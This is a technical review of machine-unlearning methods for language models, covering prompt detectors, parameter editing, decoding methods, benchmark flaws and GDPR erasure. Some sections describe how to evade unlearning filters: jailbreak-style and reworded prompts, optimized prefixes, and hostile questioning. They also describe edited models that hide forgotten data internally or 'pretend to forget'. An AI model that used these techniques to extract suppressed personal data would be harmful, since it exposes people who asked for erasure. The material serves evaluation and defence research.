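Another problem is that some scores on the forgotten subjects differ from chance. Zephyr-7B got 20.6% of the 628 economics questions right, a score so far below chance that a model guessing at random would do that badly only about once in 200 attempts. Several other models scored exactly 35.8%, well above chance. Liu and colleagues found that the corrupted prompts made these models favour answer D, which is correct for about 35% of the questions. A preference for some other letter could explain Zephyr's low score.

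Liu and colleagues still count this as random guessing, since the answers don't depend on any knowledge of economics. But a model that had never studied economics would behave differently, because it could read the question, rule out an absurd option and choose different letters for different questions. A user who received the answer D a dozen times in a row would suspect a filter.

### Unfamiliar prompts

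ECO gives no protection when the detector misses a prompt, because the original model then answers the uncorrupted prompt. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors for WMDP and the novel on rewritten prompts, as they had done for TOFU. After further training on machine-written variants, the WMDP detector missed 1% of reworded prompts, 3.5% of prompts with jailbreak-style additions, and about 1% of prompts cut down to keywords. The detector for the novel missed 0.2%, 2.6% and about 0.2%, respectively.

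These rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learned which additions worked would do better. The people who rewrote the prompts weren't attacking a particular detector in this way. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't address determined attackers and suggest training the detector against such attacks.

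*STaR* (2026) raises the concern that ECO may be less effective on models that reason through several steps before answering. ECO acts on the prompt and doesn't control the text generated afterwards, so sensitive information could emerge partway through a long chain of reasoning. *STaR* instead checks and adjusts the output at each step.

### Access and cost

To use ECO, an operator must be able to change a prompt's embeddings before they reach the model's first layer. A company that runs its own model can do this, whether or not it publishes the weights, but a customer who uses the model through a text interface can't. Soft prompts have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues present ECO as a method for closed commercial models, which is accurate for the companies that run them. Like other input-level methods, it can't protect a model with published weights.

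ECO adds little delay when it runs. On Llama-2-7B, the detector usually added between 3 and 21 milliseconds per prompt, less than 1% of the time the model took to write a long passage. The largest delay was on TOFU's forget questions, where the search for names helped raise the time from 79 to 164 milliseconds. The detector takes the same time whatever the size of the model. Tuning $\sigma$ takes more compute for a larger model, because each step runs the whole network twice on every tuning question, but an operator can reuse a value from a smaller model instead.

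## How input-level and parameter-editing methods compare

Papers that propose an input-level method usually report that it beats parameter editing. In these papers, in-context unlearning usually beat gradient ascent, and ECO and CURaTE beat most of the parameter-editing methods. But each paper used its own models, data and scores. When Gupta and colleagues tested six methods the same way in August 2026, the two input-level methods came last.

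### Six methods on one model

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on all 200 TOFU authors, then applied six unlearning methods to it. The two input-level methods were in-context unlearning and SPUL, which trains a soft prompt. The other four, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO, edit the parameters. SimNPO simplifies NPO's objective, while AltPO adds a reward to NPO for giving a plausible alternative answer. They scored all six with OpenUnlearning, a software package that runs different methods through the same tests.

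| Method | Forget quality, 1% | 5% | 10% | Model utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 |

On the 10% split, the forget-quality test easily distinguished both input-level methods from the retrained model but found no difference for any of the parameter-editing methods. The input-level methods also had lower utility, which hardly changed with the number of authors to forget. SPUL scored about 0.23 on every split and in-context unlearning 0.445, so the loss of utility seems to come from having a prefix at all.

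Neither of these methods has a prompt detector, which would have prevented that loss on most ordinary questions. Gupta and colleagues didn't include any method with a detector, so their results don't show how ECO, GUARD or CURaTE would have performed.

The original papers also used other metrics and mainly tested on tasks with labels or short answers. TOFU requires whole-sentence answers about hundreds of facts, which neither method was designed to produce.

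Gupta and colleagues argue that the older metrics make prompt-based methods look better than they are. On those metrics, SPUL had a forget accuracy of 59.5% to 64.1% and a retain accuracy of about 61%. Bhaila and colleagues used forget accuracy to mean the share of forget answers the model still gets right. If it means the same here, the soft prompt barely separated the two sets. In that case, SPUL failed on TOFU even by the older metrics, and the change of task matters more than the change of metric.

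The two families looked similar on one measure, PrivLeak, a score based on membership inference with an ideal value of zero. On the 10% split, the input-level methods SPUL and in-context unlearning scored 12.9 and −16.6, while the parameter-editing methods RMU and AltPO scored 15.2 and −12.3. Two other parameter-editing methods, NPO (7.9) and SimNPO (−1.1), did better.

### Converting forget quality into distances

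In-context unlearning's forget quality fell from 0.405 to 0.006 as the forget set grew. Forget quality is a p-value, so part of the fall may come from the larger number of questions.

If $n$ is the number of questions (40, 200 or 400) and $D$ the widest gap that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds between the two models' curves, then approximately

$$p \approx 2\left(e^{-nD^2} - e^{-4nD^2} + e^{-9nD^2} - \dots\right).$$

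When $p$ is small, only the first term matters, and

$$D \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}} .$$

If a method always left a gap of 0.12, its forget quality would be about 0.94 with 40 questions, 0.11 with 200 and 0.006 with 400.

Gupta and colleagues publish only the p-values, so the distances below are rough calculations from those values. With 40 questions, the distance can only be a multiple of 1/40, and the exact test gives p-values of 0.405 for 8/40 and 0.266 for 9/40. These match the two p-values published for the smallest split, which confirms its sample size.

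| Method | Distance, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.075 | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| AltPO | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| SPUL | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

No method moved further from the retrained model as the forget set grew. The distances for the 1% split are mostly noise, since two random samples of 40 from the same distribution are about 0.18 apart on average, compared with about 0.06 for samples of 400. In-context unlearning may have left a gap of roughly 0.1 on all three splits, but the 1% split was too small to reveal it.

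The ranking stays the same after the conversion. On the 10% split, in-context unlearning was still about three times as far from the retrained model as NPO was. A distance of 0.12 means that, at some value of the truth ratio, the number of questions below that value differs between the two models by 48 out of 400.

In 2024, Maini and colleagues measured how far apart the original and retrained Llama-2-7B models were before unlearning. On the 10% split, the p-value was $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$, which the same formula converts to a distance of 0.33. The newer model may have started at a different distance, but if it started at the same one, in-context unlearning closed almost two thirds of the gap and NPO closed nearly nine tenths. This is a much smaller contrast than 0.006 against 0.942.

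The highest scores are also somewhat suspicious. If two models had the same distribution of truth ratios and the samples were independent, p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1. But NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored above 0.9 on every split. This is probably because the two models in each test answer the same questions, so the samples aren't independent and the curves lie closer together than they would with independent samples. RMU's score of 0.581 doesn't prove that it forgets worse than AltPO, which scored 0.994, because neither test detected a difference.

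### Other tests give other rankings

Parameter editing doesn't always do as well as it did on this one model. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, ran some of the same methods on two other models. These are the forget quality scores on TOFU's 10% split from both papers:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B (Gupta and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B (Cong and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B (Cong and colleagues) |
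|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.942 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.984 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

NPO left a distance of about 0.09 on Llama-2-7B, not far from the 0.12 that in-context unlearning left on the newer model. NPO's large lead may therefore depend on the model or on how well the researchers tuned each method.

A second shared test does include methods with a prompt detector. Merchant and Levy (2026) compared more than a dozen methods on the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B in *Divergence Decoding*. Their own method changes the model's choice of the next token. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for memorization (higher means less of the forget set remains), privacy, and utility relative to the original model.

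| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| SimNPO | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| ECO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GUARD | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
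| Divergence Decoding, rank-based | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

ECO performed about as well as NPO and RMU and better than SimNPO, so a poor result for soft prompts and in-context examples doesn't mean that every input-level method performs poorly. ECO's utility of 0.62 is surprising, since Liu and colleagues found almost no loss of utility. The definition of utility may explain the difference, because OpenUnlearning penalizes incoherent answers to the forget questions, and ECO often produces them.

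GUARD's memorization and privacy scores are exactly the same as the original model's. These measures may miss GUARD's effect, because it bans words while the model generates an answer, whereas many such scores use the probability that the model gives to a pre-written answer. Deng and colleagues, who invented GUARD, found in their own test that its forget quality was clearly better than the original model's.

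The rank-based version of Divergence Decoding scored higher overall than the retrained model, which is supposed to be the standard, because it suppressed the forget set more than retraining would. Unlearning is defined as matching the retrained model, and the linear version did this better, coming close to it on all three measures.

Two research groups can get very different results for the same method, even with the same software. Unlearning from Logit Difference kept 93% of the original model's utility (0.68 out of 0.73) in Cong and colleagues' test but 42% in Merchant and Levy's, though both used the same split and the same size of Llama model. In both papers, the authors' own method came first or close to it, and researchers know best how to tune a method they invented.

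### Problems with the tests themselves

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. They used models from 2023 and 2024, but the flaws they describe are in the tests rather than the models.

One flaw in TOFU is that its invented biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess. Learning about some of the invented authors should reveal nothing about the rest. To check this, Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Forget quality partly allows for this, because the retrained model used for comparison learns the same patterns. Raw accuracy and word-overlap scores don't, so a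 correct answer about a forgotten author may be a good guess.

Results also depend on the answer format. Feng and colleagues searched for short texts that would make a model answer WMDP questions correctly, and counted how often a short enough text existed. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with versions edited by RMU and NPO. When the model chose among four letters, both methods lowered the success rate a little. When it wrote out the answer, RMU lowered the rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. The ranking of the two methods could therefore depend on which format a benchmark uses.

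A test prompt can also supply the knowledge it is supposed to detect. Earlier researchers had optimized a 100-token prefix that brought an unlearned model to nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can hold about 15 bits, so the prefix could hold about 1,500. Recording the correct letter for 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes around 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle have contained those answers.

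To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it memorized the questions, then optimized a prefix on that model. When they gave the prefix to the original model, which had not been trained on the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The calculation gives only an upper limit, and a prefix optimized on seven questions is unlikely to contain a full answer key, but it could contain useful hints, such as a preference for certain kinds of option.

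The same caution applies to input-level unlearning, because a prefix may lower a score by adding something false, as CAP's prefixes did in misstating how the anthrax spores had spread. In such cases, the lower score measures how easily the model can be misled.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test adds, and test every answer format users are likely to need. None of the comparisons above fully meets the second recommendation. TOFU's questions all ask for short factual answers, and WMDP consists entirely of multiple-choice questions with four options.

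### Parameter editing for a long series of requests

Parameter editing damages the model more as removal requests accumulate, whereas CURaTE only requires its operator to add an entry to a list. *FIT to Forget* presents FIT, a parameter-editing method designed to reduce this damage. FIT takes three steps for each new request.

FIT first removes text that repeats earlier requests, because training against the same words repeatedly can make the model unable to use them. It divides the request into chunks and compares their embeddings with those of past requests. A close match can still contain new information, since "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are similar sentences about different people. For each close match, FIT measures the model's loss on the request with and without the chunk, and drops the chunk only if the loss barely changes.

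Next, FIT chooses how harsh a method to use. It estimates how much the model depends on the requested text by measuring how much the loss changes when the text's embeddings change slightly, which takes little compute. If the loss changes little, FIT trains the model on random labels, which is a harsh method. If the change is moderate, it uses NPO, and if the change is large, it adds a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text.

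In the last step, FIT switches off each layer in turn and records how much the loss changes. It then trains only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect on that request.

The test data consisted of 600 synthetic texts containing personal information, imitation copyrighted work or harmful statements. FIT removed 300 of them, one per request. The forget and retain scores below measure closeness to a retrained model:

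$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{retrained}}}-1\right|\right),$$

where $F$ combines the probability of the right answer, word overlap and accuracy. If the retrained model has $F = 0.4$, an unlearned model scores 0.75 with either 0.3 or 0.5. These are the results after all 300 requests:

| Model | Method | Forget | Retain | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
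| Llama-3-8B | Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| | NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| | FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| | NPO | 0.48 | 0.40 | 72.1% | 57.9% |
| | FIT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 79.2% | 74.3% |

FIT prevented most of the damage that NPO caused and used about half as much GPU memory. FIT's choice among harsher and milder methods mattered most. Without this choice, the retain score on Llama-3-8B fell to 0.07 and the mathematics score fell to 14.1%.

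Qwen3-14B still lost more than ten points in mathematics, which was unrelated to the requests. The retain scores of 0.71 and 0.78 show that FIT changed what the models had learned from the other 300 texts, even though MMLU scores barely changed. The experiment tests a long series of requests but not a large amount of data, because 300 short texts are fewer than the 400 questions in TOFU's largest split.

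*FIT to Forget* doesn't compare FIT with CURaTE. The closest comparison is with O3, which, like CURaTE, relies on a detector. O3 scored 0.64 and 0.63 on Llama-3-8B, below FIT, and 0.86 and 0.75 on Qwen3-14B, nearly the same as FIT.

### Decoding methods as a third option

Like Unlearning from Logit Difference, Divergence Decoding adjusts the large model's logits at each step, but it uses two small models instead of one: $p$, which has seen the forget set, and $q$, which hasn't. The difference between them serves as an estimate of what the forget set contributed. If $\ell$ stands for a model's logits and $P$ for the large model, the linear version uses

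$$\ell = \ell_P + \alpha(\ell_q - \ell_p).$$

In the earlier made-up example about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the large model gave "Historical" a logit of 9 and "Romance" a logit of 5. If $p$ gives them logits of 8 and 3 and $q$ gives both 4, then with $\alpha = 1.5$ "Historical" falls to $9 + 1.5(4-8) = 3$ and "Romance" rises to $5 + 1.5(4-3) = 6.5$. The rank-based version instead blocks a fixed number of tokens, such as the 20 on which $p$ and $q$ diverge most.

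TOFU suits this design very well because Merchant and Levy could use a retrained 1-billion-parameter model as $q$. But to remove something learned from the web, the operator would have to find or build a small model that was never trained on the relevant pages.

The small models should also belong to the same family as the large one. With small models from other families, the overall scores on TOFU were between 0.44 and 0.59, well below the original 0.78 and 0.85, although Merchant and Levy describe the results as close to the originals.

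Cong and colleagues use two small models differently. Their method, EASE, subtracts the logits of a model trained on the forget set and similar retained examples, then adds back the logits of a model trained only on those retained examples. The addition is meant to restore neighbouring knowledge that the subtraction removes. When Cong and colleagues picked the retained examples at random instead of by similarity, model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

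They object to any method that fixes in advance the form of the answer to a forget question, whether a refusal or a random guess. Suppose the retrained model gives a group of answers a 30% probability because the retained data supports them. A method that holds the whole group below 5% then differs from the retrained model by at least 25 percentage points. But if the method suppresses fewer answers, the model may still output a reworded version of the forgotten fact.

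This matters most when one question covers both forgotten and retained knowledge. Cong and colleagues wrote 232 questions, each about one forgotten author and one retained author, and tested them on Llama-3.2-1B. They scored the answers by word overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | Retained author | Forgotten author |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.255 | 0.374 |
| Retrained model | 0.246 | 0.282 |
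| NPO | 0.165 | 0.310 |
| SimNPO | 0.251 | 0.365 |
| EASE | 0.259 | 0.245 |

NPO reduced overlap on the retained author by a third, and SimNPO removed almost nothing. EASE preserved the retained half but pushed the forgotten half below the retained model's level. The comparison included no method that alters or refuses a whole prompt, as ECO and CURaTE do. Such a method would probably harm the retained half as well.

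Running two extra models increases computation by about $2n/N$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the large model and $n$ is the number in each small one. Two 1-billion-parameter models therefore add about 25% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. The added delay is much smaller if the operator runs the models at the same time on separate hardware. Merchant and Levy measured an added delay of less than 0.1% for most combinations and up to about 0.5% for the rest.

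The operator can also train the large model to imitate the combined system and then discard the small ones. This turns a decoding method into a parameter-editing one. The parameter-editing version scored 0.73 overall on TOFU, higher than NPO's 0.67.

### Side effects and cost

The table below combines results from tests on different models, so it is only a rough guide. The first column covers in-context examples, standing instructions and soft prompts. The second covers methods such as ECO and CURaTE, which act only on flagged prompts.

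| | Prefix on every query | Action on flagged queries | Parameter editing | Decoding with small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | often falls | almost unchanged | small losses to complete collapse | almost unchanged if the small models fit |
| Adjacent knowledge | may fall too | lost where the detector raises false alarms | usually suffers most | depends on the retained examples |
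| Accumulated requests | prompts grow, or soft prompts need new training | list is quick to extend, but false alarms rise | damage builds up, more slowly with FIT | small models need new training |
| Added time per query | 1.2 seconds after 20 deletions on Llama-2-7B | usually under 0.1 seconds | none | under 0.5% with extra hardware |
| Access needed | text, or weights for soft prompts | text, or embeddings for ECO | weights | logits and a matching vocabulary |

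The methods in the second and third columns affect adjacent knowledge differently. Parameter editing tends to weaken many neighbouring answers. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-2-7B, word overlap fell sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts. A detector leaves most neighbouring answers intact but spoils a few completely. Someone who asks about Omar Diaz may or may not prefer a slightly less reliable model to one that treats him as part of Lena Vogt's request.

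As in Muresanu and colleagues' break-even calculation for ERASE, the cheaper choice depends on how busy the service is. Merchant and Levy use a standard approximation in which a model with $N$ parameters performs about $6N$ arithmetic operations for each token in training and $2N$ for each token in use. If editing the model takes $T$ training tokens, and the alternative is a prefix of $L$ tokens, the costs are equal after

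$$Q = \frac{6NT}{2NL} = \frac{3T}{L}$$

queries. The size of the model cancels out.

Suppose an operator wants to remove 400 questions and trains on them together with 400 retained ones. With 60 tokens per question and ten passes over the data, $T$ is 480,000. A 300-token prefix would then use as much compute as the training after 4,800 queries, which a popular service might receive within minutes.

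This calculation understates the compute that parameter editing needs, because the first attempt rarely finds the best settings. Merchant and Levy tried eight learning rates for each parameter-editing method. Eight full training runs would raise the break-even point to 38,400 queries. With input-level methods, an operator who puts the same prefix before every query can store the network's intermediate results for that prefix and avoid much of the repeated computation.

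A detector changes the result far more. Suppose the large model has 8 billion parameters, and a detector with 100 million reads every 50-token question. The detector performs 10 billion operations per query, compared with 4.8 trillion for the prefix. If it flags one query in a thousand and only flagged queries get the prefix, the average query takes about 15 billion extra operations. A single training run then uses less computation only after about 1.6 million queries. Each new removal request raises that number, because it requires training the model again.

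Neither method takes much compute on a small model. Cong and colleagues measured 73 seconds per pass for NPO and 39 for gradient difference, using a 1-billion-parameter model and the 10% split. At that rate, ten passes of NPO take about 12 minutes, and the operator will probably spend more time checking the edited model for damage than editing it.

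## What stays in the model and whether that counts as removal

Input-level methods leave in the model everything it learned in training. Anyone who can run the model without the added instruction, the learned vectors or the corrupted embeddings gets the original answers. Critics therefore object that these methods hide data without removing it.

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, from *suppression*, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in the outputs. Retraining without the data is removal, and filtering is suppression. They also count most methods that edit a trained language model as suppression, because these make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the model can't produce it.

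Hu and colleagues state the objection more formally. Let $L$ be a system's average error on questions about the forget set, where 0 means that every answer is right and 1 that every answer is wrong. They call a system $\alpha$-effective and $\beta$-robust if

$$L(\text{in normal use}) \ge \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(\text{after an audit}) \le \beta .$$

The auditor may inspect and change any part of the system. A low $\beta$ is bad because it means the auditor recovered the answers. The difference $\alpha-\beta$ measures how much of the apparent forgetting was concealment. With an input-level method, the auditor only has to pass the plain question to the unchanged network, which is $\pi$ in the three-part description. The original model had memorized every answer, so $\beta$ would be 0 however well the method worked in normal use.

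### Open, hosted and leaked models

How much this matters depends on who can reach the weights. If a developer publishes them, an input-level method protects nothing.

On a hosted model, users can only send text, and the company decides what happens to it before it reaches the model. The protection lasts as long as every route to the model includes the filter. A second product built on the same model, or an internal testing tool, would give the original answers if someone forgot to add the filter.

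If a hosted model leaks, anyone with a copy can run it without the company's safeguards. If the company had honoured removal requests with a stored list, the leak would undo all of those removals at once, however old they were. Parameter editing offers more protection, but only if the company has also deleted its copies of the original model. Many companies would want to keep one in case an edit damaged the model.

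Lizzo and Heck count reversibility among the advantages of add-on modules that leave the parameters intact. Reversibility helps an operator correct a mistaken removal, but it is a problem for the person who asked for the removal, because the removal can be undone.

### What parameter editing leaves behind

The objection would favour parameter editing if editing erased the data. Hu and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B on records of 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They then applied five parameter-editing methods and audited the edited models with full access to their internals.

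The most striking result came from GA+KL, a variant of gradient ascent. When asked for a postcode it was meant to forget, the edited DeepSeek model produced nonsense, but the audit still recovered nearly 97% of the postcode characters. The test covered only five people, with four questions about each person's six-character postcode, so the audit got about four of 120 characters wrong.

Preference optimization, which trains a model to reply to forget questions with a refusal, hid the data in a similar way:

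| Attribute | DeepSeek-7B, error before → after audit | Qwen3-8B, error before → after audit |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 → 0.10 | 0.85 → 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.57 → 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.30 |
| Social insurance number | 0.53 → 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.27 |

An error of 1 stands for 20 years or more, so an error of 0.03 on the year of birth means the recovered year was off by about seven months on average.

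The same audit recovered nothing useful from a retrained model. The model's errors rose or fell slightly, as they would if one guess replaced another. The information the audit found in the edited models was therefore left over from training on the forgotten data.

NPO resisted recovery much better. Its error on years of birth was 0.55 before the audit and only slightly lower afterwards. An error of 0.55 is close to what a model without the data should get, because all the years lay between 1975 and 2005, and random guesses in that range would have an average error of about 0.49. Hu and colleagues instead take it as a sign of incomplete forgetting, because other methods scored above 0.8. A wider search did, however, find traces of the postcodes and insurance numbers in the NPO model. Across the methods, settings that resisted recovery often substantially damaged the rest of the model's knowledge.

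An attacker doesn't always need the weights to extract an answer. Gupta and colleagues tested hostile questions on four edited models that had done well, or fairly well, on plainly worded questions. They applied eight kinds of attack to the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% split, and an automated judge decided whether each reply revealed the answer.

| Model | Attempts that drew out the fact |
|---|---|
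| No unlearning | 87.5% |
| RMU | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% |
| NPO | 72.8% |

By this measure, editing the parameters prevented at most 15 leaks in every 100 attempts. However, the judge used a low threshold, scoring replies from 0 to 1 and counting anything above 0.2 as a leak. When a person checked ten replies, the judge was right about seven. It counted two plausible but wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

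A model retrained without the forgotten data would have been a useful comparison. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, answers from a model that had never seen the forgotten authors still shared many words with the correct answers, and the judge's scores correlated closely with word overlap. Some of the "leaks" may therefore have been guesses that any model could make.

Gupta and colleagues left in-context unlearning and SPUL out of their attacks because both did so badly on the larger splits. But they ran the attacks on the smallest split, where in-context unlearning had not clearly failed, so it would have been useful to test its resistance to hostile questions. In an input-level system, a hostile prompt reaches the original model as soon as the added text stops working.

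### Why an edited model can hide an answer

A second paper titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can stop giving an answer that it still represents internally. (The 2025 paper with the Mount Fuji example has the same main title.) The network's final step turns a vector $R$ of activations into one logit per token. Suppose moving $R$ in some direction $v$ adds 5 to every logit. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 would then have 7 and 6, but softmax would still give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Information stored along $v$ therefore has no effect on the output.

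If $S$ is the sensitive fact, $Z$ the output token and $C$ the text so far, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The left side is the information about the fact in the output. On the right, $\varepsilon$ measures how unevenly a move along $v$ changes the logits, and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of the fact. Training can bring $\varepsilon$ to zero by changing only the final step, and then the output contains no information about the fact. The information in $R$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so it can stay as large as before.

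The proof shows that such hiding is possible, and the experiments suggest it happens. The correct answer to one question about a news article was 2005. Three edited versions of Llama-2-7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a small decoder that read their activations a few layers before the end produced 2005 for all three. The decoder had trained on other questions from the forget set, which may have helped it.

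Their own method, PARS, trains the model against such decoders at several layers. On the news data, briefly retraining a PARS-treated model on part of the forget set brought back 61% less of the memorized wording than retraining a model treated with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist such retraining. The reduction was only 19% for knowledge of the facts.

### Models that "pretend to forget"

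In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used a single round of training to teach a model to obey requests in the prompt, where the operator puts a name between two special markers. If the answer to the question is that name, the model should reply "forgot", and otherwise it should answer normally. For example, if a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should reply "forgot" when the marked name is "Paris" and "Paris" when the marked name is "Japan".

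On questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B output "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, and answered 80% of the other questions correctly. On general world facts, which it had not been trained on, it output "forgot" in 92% of the cases where it should have, and answered 43% of the other questions correctly. The version published in 2025 adds tests on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people.

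To see what happened inside the model, they applied its final output step to the activations at each layer, which indicates the word the model would produce if it stopped there. "Paris" appeared in the inner layers while the model was reading the end of the prompt, and "forgot" replaced it only at the last layer. They conclude that the model pretends to forget. The model could have been copying "Paris" from the prompt, but "Paris" also appeared when the marked word was "Japan".

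These measurements show roughly where in the network the reply changes, but they can't show an intention, which the word "pretend" suggests. The numerical evidence is also weaker than the example. For each question, Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers at which the correct answer was the top candidate. The averages they report range from 0 to 0.42, so by their formula the correct answer was usually not the top candidate at any layer.

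The lowest scores on this test came from models in which only the last layer was trained. Training the last layer leaves all the earlier ones unchanged, so these models still contained whatever knowledge the original model held in those layers. Their low scores therefore can't be a sign of more aggressive forgetting, as they were taken to be, and a low score on this test is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed.

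### What the operator has to keep

The operator of this system has to name what should be forgotten in every prompt meant to trigger forgetting. Other input-level methods have a similar drawback, since a system can only detect a forbidden subject if it has some description of it.

| Method | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | the deleted examples, with wrong labels |
| Written instruction | the name of the subject |
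| Retrieval | a description of the subject |
| SPUL | vectors trained on the forget set |
| ECO | a classifier trained on the forget set |
| GUARD | a classifier and the forgotten answers |
| CURaTE | an embedding of each request |

Bogen and colleagues make the same point about copyright. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so its developer probably trained it on pictures of him. Even if the developer removed every such picture from the model's training data, the system as a whole would still contain the information.

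The entries in the table differ in how much they would reveal if stolen. GUARD's store contains the answers, while CURaTE's contains only embeddings. Nobody can read the embeddings directly, but a thief who also had the embedding model could test guesses against them. If the embedding of "What is Lena Vogt's diagnosis?" matched a stored one, the thief would learn that Vogt had asked to hide her diagnosis, though not what it was.

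Parameter editing also needs the forget set, but only during training, so the operator can delete it afterwards. Even a company that retrains from scratch may need a record of past requests, because its next web crawl could collect the same page again. That record would only need a name or a web address, which is far less than a full set of questions and answers.

### Whether suppression satisfies a duty to erase

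Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), entitles people to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay". *Right of deletion*, a notice from the Spanish tax agency, lists grounds including withdrawn consent and data that the company no longer needs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions including freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, research and legal claims.

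An operator might defend its stored list under the exception for legal obligations, since it can't keep honouring a request it has no record of. But the exception covers only necessary processing, so keeping Vogt's name would be easier to justify than keeping her medical history in a prompt.

Whether a trained model contains personal data is disputed. Bogen and colleagues note that papers on unlearning commonly assume that Article 17 applies to models, but that lawyers and researchers still dispute this. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion because Europe's national data protection authorities, which the board coordinates, had no common position.

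The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that models are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the probability of someone extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the probability of someone obtaining that data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must judge each model separately and consider every means of obtaining the data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

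An input-level method can only help with the second condition. The first concerns the model itself, which the company can always run without the filter. It is therefore hard to see how a filter alone could make a model anonymous if someone could extract the data from its weights. Many edited models could also fail, given what Hu and colleagues recovered.

*Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) reproduces a set of theses that take the opposite view. According to these theses, language models store no personal data, so people's rights under the GDPR can't apply to the model, though they can apply to a system's inputs and outputs. On this view, a company that reliably keeps Vogt's data out of its outputs has done what the law requires, and changing the parameters would add nothing to its compliance.

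Hu and colleagues take the opposite extreme, stating without qualification that methods which leave the network unchanged don't satisfy the right to erasure because they only mask the information. The EDPB's account of absorbed data supports the factual claim that the information is only masked, but it doesn't establish the legal conclusion. Finding that a model contains personal data means that the GDPR applies, but the EDPB leaves national authorities to decide what the company must do. Their measures must be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. These range from fines to the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

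Bogen and colleagues take a position in between. They think suppression would probably not be enough if a law explicitly required a company to remove a record from the training data. Under other laws it might be enough, and it could matter whether the data comes out in ordinary use or only after an unusual attack. They also think that deleting a whole model because one person asked would probably be too broad an application of Article 17, since the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data.

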